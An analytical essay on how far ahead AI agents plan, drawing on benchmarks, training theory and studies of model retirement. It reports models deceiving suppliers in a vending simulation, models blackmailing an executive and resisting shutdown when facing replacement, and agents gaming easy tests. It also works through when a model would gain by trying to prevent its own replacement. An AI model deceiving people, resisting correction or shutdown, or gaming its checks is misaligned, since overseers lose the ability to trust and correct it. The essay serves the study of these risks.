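The best-known measurements of task horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and calls them "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each one takes a person. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form:

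P = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^b]

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, H is the task horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 27 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 90% chance of completing a three-hour task, 50% for a 27-hour task and 20% for a 108-hour task.

These averages cover tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a task horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

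In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Task horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest task horizon was about one hour. An earlier update (METR, 2026) put the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at about seven months. At that pace, task horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year, compared with tenfold when they double every 3.6 months. At the faster pace, they would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

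The growth trend in task horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because METR's older task set contained few very long tasks. A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative assumption. But people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as those differences would raise or lower the task horizons by a factor of 2.3. An estimate of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

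Some tenfold increases in task length are also easier for AI to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress could slow down or speed up on longer tasks for the same reason, so the 22-month extrapolation to a working year is uncertain.

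### What a long task horizon leaves out

METR warns that a task horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent is five times faster, a task that takes a person 27 hours takes the agent about five and a half. It has to pursue one aim for those hours, but it need not care about anything that happens afterwards. A longer task horizon therefore implies only a very short minimum planning horizon.

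The tasks also come with unusually clear instructions, and most have answers that a computer can check, whereas much valuable work depends on judgment and on knowing the people involved. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

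Results from ordinary work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that estimates based on METR's measurements greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. At an 80% success rate, those estimates were 33 times as long as the task horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the METR-based estimate were ten hours, OpenAI's figure would be about 18 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones, so the gap is weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

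A researcher may need only an hour to choose a research direction, but she has to judge what will matter in three years. Success at long programming tasks does not show that a model can make that judgment, or that it would give weight to the result.

### A simulated year in business

Tests in which models run a business come closer to measuring long-term planning, because early decisions affect later profits. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and scores it on its bank balance after a year. The model must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and deal with complaints. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported these average balances.

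| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Current models can keep a simple business going for hundreds of simulated days. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so newer models did not always do better.

The three newest models in the table also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A known final day gives a model less reason to protect its reputation, just as a known retirement date undermined cooperation between neighboring rulers in the repeated game. More frequent cheating toward the end of the year would suggest that the models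 were weighing the future business they stood to lose. If cheating was just as common in the first month, they probably either expected no punishment or did not think that far ahead.

Claude Fable 5.2 failed in a different way in November, finishing 12th. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that the model recognized the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly, and it missed the wholesale prices because it placed only small orders.

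Distrust of suppliers explains the model's small orders better than a lack of concern for profits later in the year. Children similarly waited less for a second marshmallow after earlier promises had been broken. The distrust was also partly justified, because the test does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. Short-sighted behavior is therefore not a reliable sign of a short planning horizon in AI agents or in people.

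Andon Labs has since had AI agents run real companies, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business. It spent only $65 per business on advertising.

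These losses are good evidence that the models could not find customers quickly, but they are little evidence about long-term planning. Most human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours. In such a short test, an advertisement that brings in customers a month later counts only as an expense, and a model that did nothing would have beaten every entrant.

### How training could set the planning horizon

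Developers teach agents to carry out tasks mainly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, training favors behavior that raises:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

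The same discount factor γ can encourage very different planning horizons, because it applies to steps, and a step can represent any length of time. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. That reward is less than two hours away if a step is one minute of computer work, but more than three months away if a step is one day in a simulated business.

The length of the episode is a separate limit. Developers often score a language model once, at the end of the episode, and do not discount that score (γ = 1). The agent then has as much reason to care about the last step as the first. Rewards after the episode ends are not counted, so training gives the agent no direct reason to care about them.

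How far ahead an agent plans also depends on what its score measures. Suppose a programming agent can fix a fault with a quick patch that will cause trouble next year, or with a cleaner repair that will not. If a program only checks whether the software works today, both fixes get the same score. If an experienced engineer also judges how easy the code will be to maintain, the cleaner repair scores higher. The agent then learns to do what an engineer thinks is good for the future, even though the episode still ends today.

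In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that deliberately uses this difference, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary training, an early step gets credit for any later reward it makes possible. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its own immediate score, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

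An agent that writes tests for a program before writing the program could make the tests so easy that almost any program would pass.

| | Easy tests | Demanding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score for the tests | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reward for passing them later | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total in ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Credit to the test-writing step under MONA | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests because they make the reward in the next step easier to get, while MONA favors demanding ones. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to spend early steps gaining resources or influence unless the overseer approves of those steps. But it may never learn a good plan if the overseer can't see the plan's value in advance. MONA also depends on an overseer who is hard to fool, because the agent is still rewarded for steps that only look useful.

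### Why a short horizon might be enough

Most paid work, such as translating a document, preparing a tax return or repairing a website, has an end and does not require an agent that cares about the next century. Carlsmith counts an adequate time horizon among the conditions for seeking power. He sees no strong commercial argument for agents with unlimited concern for the future, and thinks developers could probably get a large amount of useful mental work from systems that focus only on short periods.

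However, some valuable tasks last for years. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over the next five years and managing someone's retirement savings. An agent that ignored everything after this quarter would be bad at both. A developer could divide the work into short pieces and let a person choose the long-term strategy, but customers may prefer an agent that does the whole job, especially if a competitor offers one.

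Long tasks are hard to train for directly because developers might have to wait five years for a score. They can instead use simulations such as Vending-Bench, which cover a year much faster than real time, or reward an early sign of success, such as growth in the number of customers. Either method could produce an agent that plans years ahead in the simulation but pursues the wrong goal in a real company. An agent that learned to value customer numbers might keep spending more to attract new customers than they bring in.

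### Caring about what happens after the episode

An agent may care about what happens after a training episode ends, even though training rewards only what happens during it. Suppose two agents each run a shop for one simulated year. One wants the highest bank balance on the last day, and the other wants the shop to prosper forever. They make much the same decisions until December, when the first stops buying stock. If the second spends $300 that month on goods to sell in January, it ends the year with $300 less in the bank.

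Training removes an agent's concern for the distant future only where that concern lowers its score. Suppose two agents each run a business, and only one cares about next year. If the score counts only the bank balance, training will work against the longer horizon, though only through a few decisions near the end. If the score also counts unsold stock at its full cost, both agents do equally well, and we can't tell from their scores which one cares about next year.

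Long-range aims could still arise without anyone intending them. Carlsmith suggests that an agent that learns to avoid harm might interpret "harm" to include harm in the distant future. Language models also learn from books and articles by people who cared about their grandchildren, their countries and the climate, so concern for the future may be present before reinforcement learning begins. An agent that already had long-range aims and understood its situation would also have a reason to score well in training, because a low score might lead training to change those aims.

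Short training episodes alone cannot guarantee a short planning horizon, but this does not show that current agents have long-term aims. A simple goal such as "pass the tests" also explains high scores on short tasks, and there is no obvious reason why training would add a concern for the next century. A developer could test for long-term aims by giving an agent choices that affect what happens after the task ends, such as whether to spend its last few minutes preparing for work that nobody has assigned.

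### Choices between sums of money

Researchers have also tried to measure language models' patience with the kind of questions they ask people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount M that a model would value as much as $1,000 now, and took 1,000/M as the weight the model gave to money at that date. For example, if a model values $2,000 in a year as much as $1,000 now, the weight is one half.

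The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Among other models, larger ones fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. Because a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

This conclusion does not follow from the shape alone. The table compares three hypothetical agents, with k measured per month.

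| Discounting | Weight after 12 months | Weight after 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 45% | 14% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 8% | 2% |
| Exponential, 1% a month | 89% | 55% |

The exponential agent values money received in five years far more than either hyperbolic agent does. The curve's shape is more useful for predicting whether an agent will reverse its plans as a reward approaches. Mazeika and colleagues also left models out of their main analysis if their answers did not produce a consistent curve, so its results describe only models that discount consistently.

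It is also unclear whether the answers measure the model's own patience or that of the people whose writing it was trained on. A language model normally has nothing to spend $1,000 on, so when it chooses the immediate money, it may be predicting what a person would choose. That would explain the hyperbolic curve, since many people's choices fit one too. Larger models might then fit the curve better because they imitate people better, not because they care more about the future.

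Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that models' stated preferences affect their other answers. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and compared each reply with the preferences the model had expressed when choosing between two options. The largest models named their most preferred option more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance if there are many options. But these replies are still only answers to questions, and the model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

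The same study tested whether models preferred outcomes that would give an AI more power. Models moderately preferred power that does not involve force, regardless of their size, while larger models were more opposed to power that does. If the hyperbolic curves reflected growing concern for the future, the models' stated preferences did not show a growing preference for power alongside it.

A better test would compare a model's answers with its behavior in a task where it must decide whether to wait for a return. Suppose a supplier in a simulated business offers $1,000 worth of goods for $900 to anyone who pays two months early. Accepting earns an 11% return in two months. If a model says in a questionnaire that it would need a 50% return to wait two months for money, but then accepts the supplier's offer, the questionnaire is a poor guide to how it runs a business. A refusal wouldn't necessarily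 show impatience, because the model might be short of cash or doubt that the supplier will deliver. Measures of patience are poor predictors of even people's financial decisions, so there is little reason to expect a few questions to predict a language model's decisions well.

### Games that may end at any time

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied how models behaved when the expected length of a game changed. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between neighboring rulers, where cooperating means holding back and defecting means raiding. Each game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, and the players knew the chance.

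As in that game, the threat of retaliation can support cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. That chance was 90% and 75% in two of the tournaments but 25% in the third. The more advanced models from Google and OpenAI cooperated at the following rates.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
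| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini did not. The tournaments copied successful players and removed unsuccessful ones. When matches were likely to end soonest, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while GPT-4o mini lost both of its places after two phases.

The 96% figure for GPT-4o mini is based on only about 120 moves. Games lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so roughly three quarters of the moves were opening moves, and a player that cooperated first and planned to retaliate later would rarely have had the chance. GPT-4o mini still did not respond to the incentive to defect from the start, but the tournament could hardly test how it would have behaved in longer games.

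The models also explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their reasoning about the length of the game affected what they did. Gemini's sharp change is good evidence for this, although each tournament ran only once. Cooperation also depended on the opponents. When the game had a 10% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 93% of the time in a tournament made up mostly of language models and a player that adapted to its opponents, compared with 85% in one where most opponents followed simple fixed rules.

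Both sets of experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and several were small even then. The 2026 models that ran vending machines for a simulated year are far more capable, and the same experiments may give different results with them.

The tournaments were also an incomplete test of patience, because the instructions included the odds of another round and the goal of maximizing total score. A model could do well by following them without caring about the future. If agents mostly take their planning horizon from their instructions, the same model could plan a few days ahead for a customer who wants a quick sale and decades ahead for one who wants control of an industry in thirty years. The customer's impatience or fear of dying could then limit what the agent tries to achieve, even though the agent does not age.

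## Whether replacing AI models works like death and succession

An AI agent does not age, but its developer usually withdraws the model behind it after a year or two, often in favor of a newer one. Retirement could limit a model's ambitions much as death limits a person's, but it could also matter very little if the new model pursues the same aims.

### How long models stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company stops offering each Claude model to developers, and OpenAI publishes a similar list. Times in the table start from the version dates in the models' names.

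| Model | Version date | Withdrawal | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Retiring an AI model is closer to a layoff than to death from old age. A retired model works as well as it did on its first day, but the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, so companies drop old ones to make room for new ones.

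Anthropic also gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI usually gives at least six months. Anthropic has said, tentatively, that it will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027. A model with web access could look up its earliest retirement date, whereas people rarely know which year they will die. In the repeated game between neighboring rulers, knowing which round would be last was enough to destroy cooperation.

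Users sometimes resist a model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes how some people had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style. When OpenAI (2026) announced a second withdrawal, for February 13, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had already used the complaints to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of what people liked about GPT-4o probably survived in the newer models.

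The campaign against retiring GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that the campaign was a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. A model that learns to please its users may gain defenders whether or not it has a goal of staying in service.

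### What becomes of a retired model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model again, so retirement need not be final. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything at other AI labs. According to OpenAI's list of withdrawals, some developers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model, but the list includes no promise about weights.

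Companies may not last very long, as Daepp and colleagues found, but many end in mergers, and a buyer would have good reason to keep valuable model weights.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Claude Opus 3, which left regular service on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company has kept the model available to paying users and agreed to publish its essays, but does not promise to do the same for other models.

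Opus 3 said in its interview that it was at peace with retirement, but added, "I deeply hope that my 'spark' will endure in some form". That would suggest a bequest motive in a person, but it is weak evidence of one in a language model, because the model has learned from many human farewells and Anthropic warns that the interview setting can bias the answers.

### What would count as death

A person's body, memories and aims normally end together. In an AI system, some of these can end while others continue, so what counts as death depends on what the agent cares about.

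If an AI agent cares only about the conversation it is having, its planning horizon is minutes or hours, and a retirement next year is irrelevant. Many conversations with the same model run at once, and each ends when its user stops replying. If the agent cares about keeping one set of weights in service, its horizon is a year or two, or longer if it also values the chance that somebody will run the stored weights again.

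A character or a set of aims could last much longer than either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that memories, beliefs and goals can sit in files outside the model. Most of them then stay in place when the model changes, although the new model may use them differently. An agent that runs a shop could keep its supplier list, bank account and sales targets when its owner switches to a newer model.

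But a character can also disappear while the weights stay the same. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), some agents seemed to converse normally but identified themselves as the underlying model instead of their assigned character. Fifteen turns of earlier conversation were not enough to sustain the character once the agent's standing instructions no longer stated it. On the view that the character is what persists, editing a paragraph of instructions could do more damage than retiring the model.

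The survival of a set of aims depends on how often successors keep them. Suppose each model serves for 14 months and there is a chance s that its successor will keep the aims. They will then last, on average:

T = 14/(1 − s) months

| What the agent cares about | What ends it | Rough planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The user stops | Minutes to days |
| One set of weights in service | Retirement | 1 to 2 years |
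| Aims that half of successors keep | A successor with other aims | 2.3 years |
| Aims that 90% of successors keep | A successor with other aims | 12 years |
| Aims that 99% of successors keep | A successor with other aims | 117 years |

An agent that cared about its aims could therefore have reason to invest for decades, even though no model stays in service for more than 14 months. Replacement might even help the agent, because a new model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, unlike a founder's children, who are usually less able than the founder.

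### Little to gain or little time left

A model that wants to stay in service but expects to be replaced in 14 months gains nothing from a plan that takes five years to succeed. On this reasoning, frequent replacement should discourage models from slowly accumulating power. But if the model expects a successor with different aims, it may have reason to act while it can, like an old ruler who sees a last chance to recover a lost province.

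A simple calculation shows when each prediction is likely to hold. Suppose a model achieves 1 unit of whatever it values in each month of service, and it could try to prevent its own replacement. If the attempt succeeds, it serves for another ten years. If it fails, the developer shuts it down immediately and chooses a successor with entirely different aims. If the model makes no attempt, it serves out its remaining m months, and a successor then achieves a share s of what it would have achieved itself. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

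p > [m + s(120 − m)]/120

| How much the successor would achieve of the model's aims | Chance needed with 12 months left | Chance needed with 1 month left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.8% |
| Half | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% |

A model nearing retirement becomes much more willing to gamble if its successor shares none of its aims, but hardly more willing if the successor shares most of them. A developer who wanted models to accept replacement would therefore gain more from giving successors similar aims than from keeping each model in service a little longer.

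Keeping the weights could help for the same reason. A model with 12 months left that expected a successor with entirely different aims would need a 10% chance of success. If it also saw a 20% chance of returning to service for the rest of the ten years, it would need a 28% chance. Anthropic made its commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

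All of this assumes that the model cares about what happens after its current task and has no objection to sabotage itself. A model that thought sabotage was wrong might refuse to attempt it, however likely it was to succeed.

### Tests with fictional replacements

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model managed the company's email, where it learned that a new model would replace it later that day and found damaging personal information about the executive responsible. The researchers counted how often it resorted to blackmail. In one version, the model had an assigned goal and its replacement had the opposite one. In another, the model had no assigned goal and the emails said the replacement had the same priorities. The table shows six of the models.

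| Model | Replacement with opposite goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Fifteen of the 16 models used blackmail less often when the replacement shared their goals, and the other never used it in either version. That fits the idea that a similar successor makes replacement easier to accept, but the versions also differed in whether the model had an assigned goal. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was still 86% when the replacement shared its goals, which is hard to explain by a conflict over aims. In their written reasoning, some models doubted that the replacement had the same goals, and some asserted that self-preservation mattered.

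No model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. In a separate test, every model leaked confidential documents at least occasionally when the company's direction conflicted with its assigned goal, even though the models were certain to stay in service. A conflict over goals was therefore enough on its own to cause misconduct.

The main criticism is that the scenarios were unrealistic. Anthropic deliberately closed off the honest alternatives and refined the scenarios until its own models misbehaved. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of cases where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of cases where it said it was being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replies that nobody should want a model to behave this way even in an unrealistic scenario.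 That is a good reason to take the results seriously, but 96% is still not an estimate of what a model would do in an ordinary office. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

Later research suggests that a model's bias against being replaced also depends on how the prompt describes the successor. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models' bias against an upgrade rose by 5 percentage points when the prompt called the successor a competitor. It fell by 8.7 points, or 16.5 for models that reason at length, when the prompt called the successor a fine-tuned version of the current model. However, the study measured only the models' stated judgments, and a developer could describe the same successor either way.

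The most recent results come from models that could take actions. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 142 scenarios in which a simulated user left the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down or handing its work to a replacement. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of cases, and in 70% of those (about 18% of all cases) the user did not get what they needed. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of cases when they faced deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restrictions.

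Agents resisted most often, in 69% of cases, when they had to give up access or computing power. This looks more like holding on to resources than avoiding death, though an agent may also need those resources to finish its task. The definition of resistance includes open argument and handing the decision back to the user, so these rates are not comparable with the blackmail rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64% of cases and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in only 4%. This large gap suggests that resistance depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and is not inevitable in capable agents.

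### Whether a model would want a better successor

A capable model might also help to build its own successor. Many accounts of AI risk assume that it would want to, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the model would often have good reason not to, because a more capable system with different aims would threaten the model just as it would threaten people.

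Giving the successor the same training would not solve this problem. Salib imagines a system that is rewarded for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal and comes to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a more capable system with the same rewards. The new system discovers that casting clips in molds is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but from the first system's point of view it has wasted the metal. In a real experiment, an AI system rewarded for opening chests similarly learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

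The first system also cannot simply write its true aims into the second, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody yet knows how to read. Even an exact copy could be a rival. If the original's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, the copy will have the same goal for itself, and each will have a reason to push the other aside, much like a ruler and a crown prince.

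Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognize this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to reliably control a successor's aims. If so, they would prefer to stop at roughly human ability until they had that control. No such preference has slowed progress so far, and METR found task horizons doubling faster in 2026 than before. But people still decide when to train a new model, so the pace of progress is weak evidence of what models would choose.

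The argument is strongest for a newly trained successor. Faster chips or better tools would make a system more capable with less risk to its aims than a new successor would pose, and Salib accepts that hardware upgrades would be relatively safe. He also notes that a system might gladly accept replacement by a successor that fully shared its highest priorities, as a founder might retire in favor of a perfect heir.

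Software could come closer to producing that heir than any parent can, because a computer can copy a model's weights exactly, while parents cannot copy their values into a child. A model could also make small changes, check each new version against a stored original and discard any version whose aims had shifted. This advantage over parents is clearest for exact copies, which are no more capable than the original. It is much less certain for improved versions, because a version whose aims had already changed might try to pass the check.

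### Traits that pass through training data

Models can pass on some traits without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and use them to train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it is sometimes much more likely to name cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

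Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before any training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the instructions it had trained with, and in 13% without them.

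Subliminal transfer is much stronger when teacher and student are closely related. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer even between different models, and when training adjusted all the weights. Among the students that showed the effect most clearly, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model, but less than 1 point when they had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two families of larger models. A developer that trains each new generation from scratch should therefore expect much weaker inheritance through this route than one that keeps modifying the same model.

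Teacher models can pass on skills as well as preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data picked up skills such as counting letters. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different one, so that a preference for one color might become a preference for another. A model that relied on this process to preserve its aims could not be sure which aims its successor would acquire.

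In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a liking for owls through ten generations of AI models, each trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation, then lost about a tenth of its value per generation on average, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. If human children kept half of a parent's exceptional trait, only about 0.1% would remain after ten generations.

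This comparison favors the models. Every generation began as a copy of the same original model, which real successors often do not, and the researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. A liking for owls is also much simpler than a plan to gain power. But when Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, while measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. A developer who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the trait had disappeared.
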